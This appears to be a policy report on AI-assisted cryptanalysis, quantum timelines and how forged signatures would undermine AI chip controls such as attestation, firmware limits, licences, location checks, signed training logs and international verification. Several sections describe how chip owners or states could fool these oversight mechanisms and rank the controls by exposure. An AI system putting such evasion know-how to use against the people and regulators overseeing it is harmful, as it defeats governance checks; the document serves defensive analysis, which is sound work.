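The other attack was on a weakened form of AES-128. The full cipher scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. The best earlier attacks on 7 rounds stored a huge table and, at one stage, tried 256 possible values against it. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the new attack doesn't have to try them separately. Even with the extra work of computing the fingerprint, it is 200 to 800 times faster than before. It builds on work that assumes an attacker can obtain the encryptions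 of 2^105 chosen messages, so it is impractical even against 7 rounds, and it doesn't work against the full cipher.

At first the model repeatedly generated claims that the task was impossible. A researcher prompted it to try new ideas, then sent only three substantive messages over the three days in which it found the fingerprint. The whole discovery took about a week. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. They could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it, but nobody can run the AES attack.

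*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 191 tasks, each based on a real cryptographic scheme. A model had to write a program that won a formal security test against fresh secret keys, and a scheme counted as broken if either of two attempts succeeded. The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes, nearly all with no known practical attack, which the models attacked at full strength and in up to three weakened versions.

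| Schemes broken | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Second tier, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Second tier, medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Second tier, hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Second tier, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

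The full-strength figures are less alarming than they look, because only two of the 14 schemes the models broke, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in their design. The models broke ten others through programming errors in the reference code and two through gaps in the specification. SpoC skips its opening scramble when the message is empty, so two queries reveal the whole key. Mythos 5 broke KINDI by exploiting an error in its designers' published security proof. No model managed to reproduce the known attack on SIKE, which takes about an hour on a laptop.

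Three of the benchmark's creators work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first, but the automatic checks make favouritism unlikely. The results may understate what AI can now do, because the benchmark predates GPT-6 Astra and the safeguards on two newer models blocked the tests.

These attacks matter because an AI system might find a fast way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or a flaw in the algorithms meant to replace them. None of the attacks brings a quantum computer closer. Nothing in the July results comes close to a fast way to break RSA or elliptic curves. Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 are relevant to whether the replacement algorithms have a flaw.

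### How far the date could move

If the number of physical qubits doubles every 18 months, as Cloudflare guessed for Google, halving the number an attack needs brings it forward by 18 months. At that rate, Gidney's reduction from 20 million qubits to under a million brought the attack forward by six to seven years, so better attack design can matter as much as better hardware.

So far, the AI-found circuits would bring an attack forward by much less. Li and colleagues' small version uses 5% fewer logical qubits, which would bring it forward by about six weeks. Fewer gates also help a little with error correction. If a run were five times shorter, each round could have an error rate five times higher. With the suppression factor of about 5 that Senior and colleagues simulated, the code distance could then drop from 25 to 23. That would save 15% of the physical qubits in each working logical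 qubit, bringing an attack forward by about four months. The extra qubits in the circuit with the fewest gates would far outweigh this saving, so that circuit would suit a later, larger machine.

Pinnacle's dense codes would cut Gidney's total about ninefold, equivalent to nearly five years on the same scale. A neural decoder might remove one obstacle to using these codes, but engineers would still have to build the long links between qubits.

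To find out whether a new superconducting chip is any good, a company has to fabricate it, cool it to near absolute zero, connect the control electronics and measure it, and software cannot do that work. Even if an AI system proposed a better chip every day, the laboratory would learn only as fast as it could make and test them. Gidney's design also needs nearly a million qubits to work continuously for five days. Neutral atoms need no qubit fabrication, but they need lasers and control systems at a new scale. The largest array so far holds 6,100 atoms, and Physics World reports that its builders had not yet used it for computation.

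The published results therefore justify bringing forecasts forward by months, or by a few years if dense codes work at full size, but they don't justify assuming that AI will produce a CRQC by 2028. The undisclosed AI findings the NSA has referred to could change this, but outsiders can't assess them.

AI can also help defenders by finding weak schemes before anyone relies on them, as it did with HAWK. Fluri and colleagues offer their benchmark as a way to test other candidates. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because so many new standards are under review. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that public-key cryptography depends on.

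## Which AI hardware controls fail if signatures can be forged

A CRQC would weaken some AI chip controls more than others. Some depend on one signing key for a whole product line, some on a separate key in each chip, and a few on no public-key cryptography at all. Most of these controls are still proposals, but the United States is close to making one kind compulsory.

### What exists and what people have proposed

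The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

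The department could choose a method that uses no cryptography. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) and gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. The toughest option is for the chip itself to signal its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A rule that took effect within a year would mostly cover chips already designed, so these signals would probably rely on the elliptic-curve keys the chips have now.

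NVIDIA already offers Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres. In the week of the congressional agreement, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Eastland reports that it can track processors' locations for US government audits.

Stricter controls are mostly still proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. In the same year, the research organisation RAND proposed "fixed sets", which would let a chip work at full speed only with certain other chips.

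The most ambitious design is Petrie and Aarne's enclosure with a guarantee processor, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the processor also encrypts and authenticates whatever leaves the enclosure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on licences and fixed sets in parallel.

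### When the owner is the adversary

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a control, including a company evading regulations. The owner of the chips can install firmware with a forged signature and has no reason to report doing so, whereas a criminal still needs a way to get the firmware onto somebody else's machines.

Few chip owners will have a quantum computer that can forge signatures (a CRQC), but they may not need one. A firmware signature is valid on every chip that trusts the same key, so whoever forged one could sell or publish the altered firmware without sharing the private key. A government could supply such firmware to companies it favoured.

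Outsiders would have different uses for forgery, such as sabotage. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence should name the oldest firmware version a chip may run. An attacker who could deliver a forged licence to a competitor's chip could therefore stop the chip by naming a version that doesn't exist.

### One root key or 100,000 device keys

Suppose a regulator relies on attestation from 100,000 chips. Each chip has its own device key, and the maker's root key stands behind all of them. The time an attacker needs depends on which keys they have to recover:

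| Time per key | One root key | 1,000 device keys | 100,000 device keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 27 years | about 2,700 years |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 days | about 1.9 years |

Both rates come from estimates for 256-bit curves and assume one machine. Ten days is the run time of Oratomic's faster atom-based design. Ten minutes is about half of Google's estimate of 18 to 23 minutes, because half of the calculation uses only the curve's public point G and could be finished before the machine received the target's public key. This head start helps with a single urgent key, but a machine working through a long list would have to redo the first half for each key and would take about 3.4 to 4.4 years for all 100,000.

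NVIDIA's attestation keys use a 384-bit curve, which takes roughly three times as many gates to break. The slower machine would then need about a month to break the root key and 8,700 years to break the fleet's keys. The faster one would need a little over an hour for the root key and 13 to 14 years for the fleet.

An attacker who recovered the private key behind the chip-model or provisioner certificate, instead of the root key, could also certify new device identities within that part of the chain.

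A verifier can limit this damage by keeping its own list of device keys. An invented identity would not be on the list, even if its forged certificate passed verification, so the attacker would have to recover real device keys one at a time. Petrie and Aarne write that NVIDIA already supports such a table, stored locally, for checking attestation without a network connection. They suggest that every party monitoring production could publish its own table so that others could compare them. Verifiers would have to receive the tables through a channel that doesn't depend on a forgeable signature.

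Such a list helps only where an outsider checks a signature that the chip makes, as in attestation. The chip itself checks the signatures on firmware and licences, usually against one key that all chips of its type share.

### Attestation of the chip and its workload

To misreport the state of one GPU, an attacker needs the private key in its fuses. The matching public key is in the GPU's certificate. With the private key, the attacker can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign a report containing any firmware hashes they like. An ordinary computer could send that report, so an owner could sell 1,000 GPUs from the fleet and still answer every later request for them. The owner would need all 1,000 device keys, or one of the maker's keys if the verifier kept no list of the device keys it expected.

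A developer would need a different key to lie about the workload, because evidence of the workload comes from the central processor, whose maker has a separate chain of certificates. If the GPUs were genuine, the developer could leave the GPU reports unchanged and forge only the processor's.

The nonce in each request does not stop someone who can sign new reports. If attestation failed, the regulator could still send inspectors to count the chips, but the inspectors could not tell from the outside what software was running.

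### Firmware that limits performance or networking

A maker can slow a chip, or restrict which other chips it communicates with, through firmware that the owner is not supposed to replace. The maker signs this firmware with a private key. NVIDIA distributes the matching public key with its signed firmware, so the public key is easy to find. An attacker who used it to recover the private key could sign firmware that removes the limits from every chip that accepts those signatures.

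Forged firmware could also be hard to replace. Many devices have rollback protection, which rejects firmware whose version number is too low. A forger could choose a very high version number, and the chip might then reject the maker's genuine updates.

FlexHEGs depend even more heavily on signed updates. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says that nobody should be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Someone who could forge an update could change the rules too, and so bypass the check without ruining the device. Petrie and Aarne would guard against abuse by requiring signatures from several parties, such as three out of five. If all five used elliptic curves, this would only lengthen the slower attack from 10 days to 30. If three of them used quantum-resistant signatures, the attacker could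 forge at most two of the three signatures needed and would fail.

Petrie and Aarne also let an update change who may approve later updates. This is useful if a signatory's key is lost or a treaty gains a member, but one forged update could lock out all the original signatories.

In the proposed networking protocol, each guarantee processor requests permission from a governing body to form a cluster. The body replies with an approval certificate and the public keys of the permitted chips. Each processor then encrypts an AES session key for those chips. An owner who could forge the approval would be able to build a larger cluster than the rules allowed. An attacker who recovered one chip's private key could read the session keys sent to it, and then read or imitate traffic from every chip that had sent one.

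If code that the owner had not replaced measured the altered firmware, genuine attestation would reveal the change, so the owner would also have to forge the attestation. Limits built into the circuits, such as fewer or slower connections to other chips, would still work because firmware cannot add missing hardware.

### Time-limited licences

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, proposes a firmware update that would disable a chip unless it had an up-to-date licence from a regulator. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain common security features. The licence could arrive by any channel, even on a storage device, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

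An attacker would need the licence issuer's private key, and could then renew licences indefinitely. Every chip contains the matching public key. Keeping the public key out of the documentation would not help much, because anyone with one ECDSA licence and the message it signs can narrow the key down to a few candidates.

CNAS suggests licences specific to each chip, which would stop owners from sharing a genuine licence but would not stop a forger from signing a separate one for each chip with the same private key. Shorter licences would not help either. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a three-month licence lets the issuer cut off a smuggled chip within three months, but a forger would keep issuing new licences.

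Licensing would still work if each chip instead shared a different secret with the issuer, as some of the blocks in Petrie's off-switch do. But the issuer would have to protect a large database of secrets, and a thief who copied it could license every chip without a quantum computer.

### Timed location checks

A server in a known place can test how far away a chip is by sending it a nonce and timing the signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply takes four milliseconds, whatever sent it is at most 600 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which brings the likely limit down to 400 km. Time the chip spends signing makes the check less precise. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, advanced chips already have the functions these checks need, so manufacturers could introduce the checks quickly.

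The attacker needs the chip's private signing key, and the matching public key is in the chip's certificate. A smuggler with the private key could leave a cheap computer near the server to sign the replies while the chip itself ran in another country. The reply times would then show the computer's location instead of the chip's. Without the key, this trick fails because relaying each nonce to the distant chip and back takes too long.

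The number of keys a smuggler would have to break again depends on how the server identifies chips. If the server had recorded each chip's original key before export, the smuggler would have to break one key per chip. If it accepted any key with a valid certificate, breaking one of the maker's keys would be enough to certify replacement keys for the whole shipment.

Forgery would also hurt honest owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that location reports could make compliance less burdensome by letting owners prove they had not diverted their chips. If outsiders could forge those reports, owners would need some other proof.

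On-site audits would still work, but their design would matter more. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act does not require surprise visits. An owner who knows the date of an audit has time to move evidence off-site.

### Signed logs of training runs

Regulators who want to limit the size of training runs need a record of what the chips did. Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab produces such records with existing hardware. Keys in the central processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a session key signs the code and data loaded later.

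One proposal counts arithmetic operations. A guarantee processor beside each chip sends its running log with any data that goes to another chip, and the recipient merges the two logs without counting an operation twice. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate containing the combined log can go with it. Although breaking a device key usually affects only one device, if only one processor signs the certificate, an attacker needs only that processor's key to falsify the record of a run on 100,000 chips. Requiring signatures from many randomly chosen processors would make the attack slower.

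Logs also have to remain credible for years, and a signature does not prove when it was made. Once a CRQC exists, a developer could write a new log for an old training run and forge its signature. An honest developer could then no longer rely on the signature alone to show that an old log is genuine.

Hashes offer a partial solution. The chip could save hashes of its memory at random moments during training. In a later audit, the developer would have to produce memory snapshots that matched those hashes, together with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next. If the auditor had received the hashes during the run, even an attacker with every signing key could not replace them afterwards. The attacker could still submit false hashes during the run, but would then need to invent a training history that matched them when the auditor repeated the calculations.

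Power measurements provide a further check, which Petrie and Aarne consider difficult to falsify without physically changing the hardware. The auditor would need to control the meter, since a forger could sign false readings as easily as a false log.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

A seal that shows when someone has opened an enclosure does not use a key. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Although some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection. CNAS thinks tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Forged signatures are a greater risk for remote observers, who may have no other evidence that a camera feed is genuine.

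Some enclosures would report tampering themselves. They could use a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from small physical irregularities, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the wall changes the mesh and destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign attestation reports.

This works only if nobody else has the private key. An attacker who computed it from the public key could cut the wall open and keep signing reports that everything was fine. The attacker would have to repeat this for each enclosure, and an inspector could still see the damage. If the mesh also supplied a symmetric key for decrypting firmware that the chip needs, that part of the protection would still work.

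Petrie and Aarne also describe enclosures that disable the chip when opened, for example by discharging capacitors through it. A forged message cannot undo this damage. But if the firmware can switch the mechanism off for maintenance, an attacker could install firmware with a forged signature to do so before opening the enclosure.

### The controls ranked by exposure

The ranking below gives most weight to how many chips one broken key would affect, and then to how much independent evidence would remain.

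| Control, most exposed first | Key an attacker needs | Public half exposed? | Reach of one broken key | What would still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware limits and rule updates | Maker's firmware key, or enough approvers' keys | Yes, in firmware files or the chip | All chips that trust the key; less if several parties must sign | Limits in the circuits; honest measurement of altered firmware |
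| Licences with public-key signatures | Licence issuer's key | Yes, in every chip | All chips that trust the key | Separate checks that use shared secrets |
| Remote attestation | Maker's certificate key or a device key | Yes, in certificates | The fleet or one chip | A list of original device keys, which forces attacks on each chip |
| Timed location checks | Maker's certificate key or a device key | Yes, in certificates | The fleet or one chip | The distance limit, but only for the device that replies |
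| Signed training logs | Key of the processor that signs the log | Yes, in its certificate | Possibly a whole training run | Hashes the auditor already holds; recalculation; independent power meters |
| Enclosures that sign their own reports | The enclosure's key | Yes, in its certificate | One enclosure | Visible damage; automatic destruction |
| Licences with shared secrets | No public-key target | No public half | None | The whole check, unless someone steals the secrets |
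| Bandwidth limits in the circuits | None | No public half | None | The whole limit, unless someone alters the hardware |
| Physical seals and on-site inspections | None | No public half | None | The whole check, within the limits of the seals and inspectors |

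## What secret code-breaking by a state would do to AI verification

Rival states might agree to limit AI development and use AI chips to check that everyone complies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simple version in which the states that can make AI chips would add verification hardware to many of the chips in their data centres and use it to show that they were following agreed norms. The hardware would not prevent violations. States would comply because the others could see a violation and retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits themselves.

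Verification works only while each state believes the reports it receives. A state that secretly had a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), or knew of an unpublished mathematical attack, could forge its reports, and the other states would see nothing to retaliate against. Even the suspicion that a state can do this makes its reports less convincing.

### Earlier secrets in cryptography

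Intelligence agencies have been ahead of public research before. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were the first to invent public-key cryptography. James Ellis proposed the idea in a secret report in 1970. According to Bruce Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Clifford Cocks developed what was essentially RSA in 1973, and M. J. Williamson developed a method very like Diffie-Hellman key exchange in 1974.

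American academics began publishing equivalent methods in 1976, so GCHQ's lead lasted only a few years. But the agency did not disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* says one reason for the secrecy was that GCHQ wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA.

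The NSA had a longer lead with differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that studies how small changes to a cipher's input affect its output. Don Coppersmith, who helped design the US encryption standard DES at IBM, wrote in 1994 that the team had known the technique by 1974 and strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet because the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if they had published it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in the early 1990s, more than 15 years later.

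The closest precedent for forged attestation is Flame, a spying program that researchers found in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran. Its makers disguised it as a Windows update with a valid signature. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain how:

1. A certificate's signature covers only its hash, so two certificates with the same hash can share one signature.
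2. The attackers prepared an innocent-looking certificate and another that could sign Windows code, with the same hash under an old function called MD5.
3. A Microsoft licensing service signed the innocent one, and the attackers copied its signature to the other.

Researchers published the first MD5 collision, a pair of inputs with the same hash, in 2004. Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008 but overlooked this service. Marc Stevens of CWI, a Dutch research institute, expected the attackers to have used his own published method but found an unknown variant, apparently used in February 2010, more than two years before anyone discovered Flame.

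Fillinger and Stevens estimate that the secret method took about 2^49.3 hash computations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core, about 27 times as much work as Stevens's public method. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state had developed Flame, and unnamed officials told the Washington Post that it was a joint US-Israeli operation. So even a state with an attack no better than the public one could forge signatures unnoticed for two years, because one service still used a weak algorithm.

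Stevens could identify the attack because a collision leaves traces in the certificate. But a signature made with a private key that a quantum computer has recovered would be no different from a genuine one. Patrick Manley of the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly said in AFCEA's *The Real Threat of Quantum to Cryptography* (2026) that an organisation would not know an attacker had compromised its chain of trust.

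### How a small suspicion limits every report

Suppose a false compliance report normally has a 1% chance of passing. The state checking it thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a secret break that makes every forgery pass. The overall chance that a false report passes has two parts:

- The rival has a break: 5% × 100% = 5%
- The rival has no break: 95% × 1% = 0.95%

The total is 5.95%, or about 6%. A better protocol of the same kind reduces only the ordinary failure rate. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave the total at 5.1%, and even a perfect protocol would leave it at 5%. Asking for more reports doesn't help either, because a break would let every false report pass. Twelve false reports in a row have a negligible chance of passing only if there is no break and the checks are independent.

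The real figure could be higher, because a state that knows its forgeries will pass has more reason to cheat. If states that could break the cryptography were five times as likely to cheat as states that couldn't, they would make up about 21% of cheaters, and about 22% of false reports would pass.

Nobody can measure the 5%, and false alarms can raise it. In early 2023, Chinese researchers claimed that existing quantum computers could already help break RSA. Experts found no evidence that the method would work at scale, but McLaughlin (2023) reported in *Chinese researchers are making claims that, if true, would threaten national security* that the claim had created some fear that China was far ahead. A state under suspicion could not easily clear itself, because even if it opened a laboratory to show that there was no quantum computer inside, it could not prove that its mathematicians had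 not found a way to break the encryption.

If China relied on attestation from American chips, the US government might be able to order the manufacturer to sign false certificates, without breaking any cryptography. China would have to break the cryptography secretly or steal a key to forge certificates.

### Whether a state would use the secret to cheat

A state might decide that a secret break was too valuable to use for cheating. It could read its rivals' military and diplomatic messages, perhaps for years, as long as they kept trusting their algorithms. Forging compliance reports would put that access at risk. If a defector revealed a large training run that the signed reports had left out, the other side would suspect the signatures and hurry to replace its algorithms everywhere. If a state with a break would use it for forgery only one time in five, the chance of a false report passing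 in the example above would fall from 6% to 2%.

Flame is mixed evidence for this argument. Its makers used an unpublished attack to forge a signature, even though anyone who found the malware could study the attack. But the public already knew that MD5 was weak, so Flame's makers had less to lose by revealing it. Fillinger and Stevens also see no sign that the makers were holding back a better technique, since nobody had yet publicly described a way to detect such attacks.

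The case for restraint weakens as countries replace their cryptography. Once a rival has moved its messages to post-quantum algorithms, a CRQC can read only old recorded messages and whatever the rival has failed to upgrade. AI chips with elliptic-curve keys in their fuses could still be running, and forging their reports might be one of the best remaining uses for the CRQC. A state might also value a lead in AI more than the intelligence it gets from code-breaking. Restraint is therefore most likely while most secret traffic is still vulnerable, and an agreement that runs for ten or twenty years shouldn't depend on it.

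### Signs of a hidden programme

A quantum computer would be harder to hide than a mathematical discovery. A superconducting machine with half a million qubits would need enormous refrigerators, which few companies make, and extensive control electronics. Unusual orders might reveal the programme. But a forger who wants one manufacturer's root key needs only one machine, and the smaller atom-based designs could fit in a single laboratory.

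Spending is a weaker sign of a secret programme because the United States and China both fund quantum research openly. A secret programme could buy the same equipment and recruit the same specialists under cover of a public one.

A halt in publishing can reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that work on a bomb had begun. Today there are more innocent reasons not to publish. Companies withhold results to protect their business, and Google withheld its attack circuits for safety. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers were not publishing their paper on quantum attacks because of "the sensitivity of the topic", but according to an article reposted by SoylentNews, the paper had been on the journal's website all along.

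Staff may be the most likely source of a leak, though this depends on where they work. Anthropic privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November 2026, and within two weeks other people knew that something was coming. Word spread after a workshop at MIT, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson then wrote of an upcoming "major breakthrough" and that three people told Reuters Anthropic planned an announcement. GCHQ's staff, who worked under official secrecy, kept their secret for more than 20 years.

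Whistleblower schemes and interviews might expose a secret quantum computing programme with hundreds of engineers. They would be less useful for detecting a mathematical attack, which may involve very few people. One researcher supervised the AI system that found the HAWK attack in about 60 hours. The parties to an agreement have a reasonable chance of detecting a secret quantum computer over several years, but they should assume that a mathematical attack could stay hidden.

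### The dispute over publishing attacks

Cryptographers disagree about how to release a discovery that others could use. Babbush and colleagues described Google's decision to publish a proof without the circuits as responsible disclosure. Anthropic published its lattice papers in full on 30 November, after sending drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" before publication, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

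Other cryptographers want more openness. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan urged AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and publish failed attacks. He argued that uncertainty about what AI can do might drive people away from sound algorithms. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people would trust cryptography more only if those with the best AI models tried to break it.

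Publishing attempts to break the cryptography is especially useful for an agreement between rivals, because failed attempts give both sides the same evidence about how likely a secret break is. But if an attack works against chips already in use, publishing it could let other states forge those chips' reports years before anyone could replace the hardware.

Telling only one government first creates a different problem. If Anthropic's lattice attack had been practical, the US government would have known about it before the Chinese government. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare had made clear that some of the details were still secret. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) cites experts who said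 there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States knew something China did not.

An agreement could require companies and universities to report a serious cryptographic break to all parties at the same time. The discoverer could prove the break without revealing the method. The other side would choose a new public key and a message, and the discoverer would sign the message without receiving the private key. An intelligence agency could ignore such a rule, but the rule would still reduce the number of discoveries known to only one side.

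The new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on disclosure, could help assess such claims. Its 21 members work in the United States, Europe and Asia. However, its website does not state whether it has any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

### Checks that a secret break would not defeat

Inspectors could count chips, check seals and collect camera recordings in person. If they caught a cheater half the time, whether or not the cheater could forge signatures, the chance of missing a violation in the earlier example would fall from 6% to 3%. A perfect signature protocol would cut it only to 5%.

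Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept data between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three would be less independent than they appear if their data reached the verifier under the same kind of signature, because a state could use one secret break to falsify the data from all three. The last three do not need signatures, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The effectiveness of whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

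Inspectors could also deliver secret keys by hand for one-time authentication codes, which use a fresh random key for each report. A forger would have only a tiny chance of guessing a valid code, regardless of computing power or mathematical discoveries. At 32 bytes per report, a chip that reported every minute would need about 17 megabytes of keys a year. A year of keys for 100,000 such chips would take up about 1.7 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

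Because these keys are shared secrets, the host state might extract them from the chips, and the state that supplied them could use them to fabricate reports. Delivering public keys by hand would prevent an impostor from substituting a different key, but a CRQC could still recover the private key.

Hash-based signatures, whose security depends only on a hash function, would let any country check an attestation report without a shared secret. They are designed so that a collision like the one Flame used is not enough to forge a signature. But a state that wrote the firmware could use a secret collision attack to prepare two versions with the same hash, show inspectors the harmless one and run the other. The firmware measurement in the report would be the same for both. Recording hashes from two unrelated functions would make this much harder.

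Signing each report with several algorithms would also help if the verifier rejected any report unless every signature was valid. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has broken the first algorithm and a 2% chance that it has broken the second. If these were independent, the chance that it had broken both would be 0.1%. But a state that can break one algorithm is probably better than most at breaking others. If a state that had broken the first had a 20% chance of having broken the second, the chance of both would be 1%, which is still much lower than 5%.

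### Whose algorithms both sides would accept

China has its own elliptic-curve signature standard, SM2, and hash function, SM3. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals for a new generation of algorithms, although the United States had published its first post-quantum standards the year before.

Each government has reason to suspect the other's cryptographic choices. In 2006 NIST standardised a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, and in 2014 it withdrew the recommendation after leaked documents pointed to a back door. Such choices are also hard for outsiders to judge. The designers of DES quietly made it stronger, but they could not explain how without revealing differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was then secret.

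The United States and China could require each report to carry two valid signatures, one under each country's standard. Each country could then rely on its own algorithm even if it suspected a back door in the other's. Both would still have to trust that the chip does not leak its private keys, so each would want to inspect the chip's design.

Separate standards protect against a shared mathematical weakness only if the algorithms are different enough. If both countries chose signatures based on structured lattices, one discovery might break both. Hash-based signatures may be the easiest place to start, because the same design could work with an American hash function for one signature and China's SM3 for the other.

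## Recorded traffic and the protection of model weights in transit

A "harvest now, decrypt later" attack works against any traffic for which the attacker has recorded both the key exchange and the encrypted data. Switching to new algorithms protects only what the owner sends afterwards, because the owner cannot re-encrypt copies the attacker already holds.

Signatures don't have this weakness. Someone who forges a firmware signature in 2035 cannot make a chip run that firmware in 2026, and if the chip stopped accepting the old algorithm in 2034, the forgery is useless. The exceptions are old signed records that people still rely on, such as training logs. Cloudflare therefore treated recorded traffic as the main threat while a CRQC seemed far away. It made post-quantum encryption the default in 2022 and left most of the work on signatures and certificates for later. On 3 December 2026, it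 moved its deadline for completing the full post-quantum migration from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026).

Model weights are well suited to an attack that records encrypted traffic and decrypts it later, because one file contains the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap drive. Each secure web connection uses a fresh key, so if the owner sent the file over 50 parallel connections, the attacker would have to break 50 keys. That would take 17 hours at about 20 minutes per key, which is roughly Google's estimate for a 256-bit curve. It would take 16 months on the faster of Oratomic's atom-based designs, at 10 days per key.

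User conversations are harder to read in bulk because they travel over many millions of connections, and a quantum computer that takes 20 minutes per key could break only about 26,000 keys a year. An attacker would therefore have to target particular people or companies.

### Whether states are collecting encrypted traffic

People who warn about traffic harvesting often speak as if it were already happening, usually without giving evidence. According to MeriTalk, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November 2026 that if the government waited for an incident, it would be unable to protect information that adversaries had already collected. The rest of the article claims only that adversaries can collect such traffic.

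The evidence about the United States and Britain is better. In the Venona project, American code-breakers worked until 1980 on Soviet telegrams intercepted in the 1940s. They could read some because the Soviets had reused keys that should have been used only once. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how GCHQ tapped fibre-optic cables and stored the contents for about three days. NSA rules leaked the same year let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as they might help with code-breaking. A 2014 US law generally bars agencies from keeping certain intercepted communications for more than five years, but exempts encrypted ones.

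At least two states have had the means to record traffic on a large scale, and one has rules that favour keeping what it can't yet read. That is not evidence that China does the same, or that anyone is recording transfers of model weights. GCHQ's three-day limit also suggests that it could not keep everything. But a terabyte is a small amount for an intelligence agency to store, so an AI developer should assume that a state interested in its weights would record them if it could.

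### How long each secret has to last

For secrets, Mosca's inequality adds x, the number of years the data must stay secret, to y, the number of years the owner needs to switch to post-quantum methods. If the total exceeds z, the number of years until a CRQC exists, the owner is too late. The two periods add up because data sent under the old method on the last day before the switch, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years.

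By the same reasoning, traffic is at risk if it is sent under the old method later than z − x years from now. If x is greater than z, that date is in the past, and some recordings that attackers already hold will become readable while their contents still matter, however quickly the owner switches.

The table starts at the end of 2026 and assumes an AI developer takes three years to switch. The secrecy periods are also assumptions. The last column uses Project Eleven's baseline date of 2033 for a CRQC.

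| Asset | Secrecy needed (x) | Switch (y) | In time only if no CRQC exists before the end of | With a CRQC at the end of 2033, at risk if sent under the old method after the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
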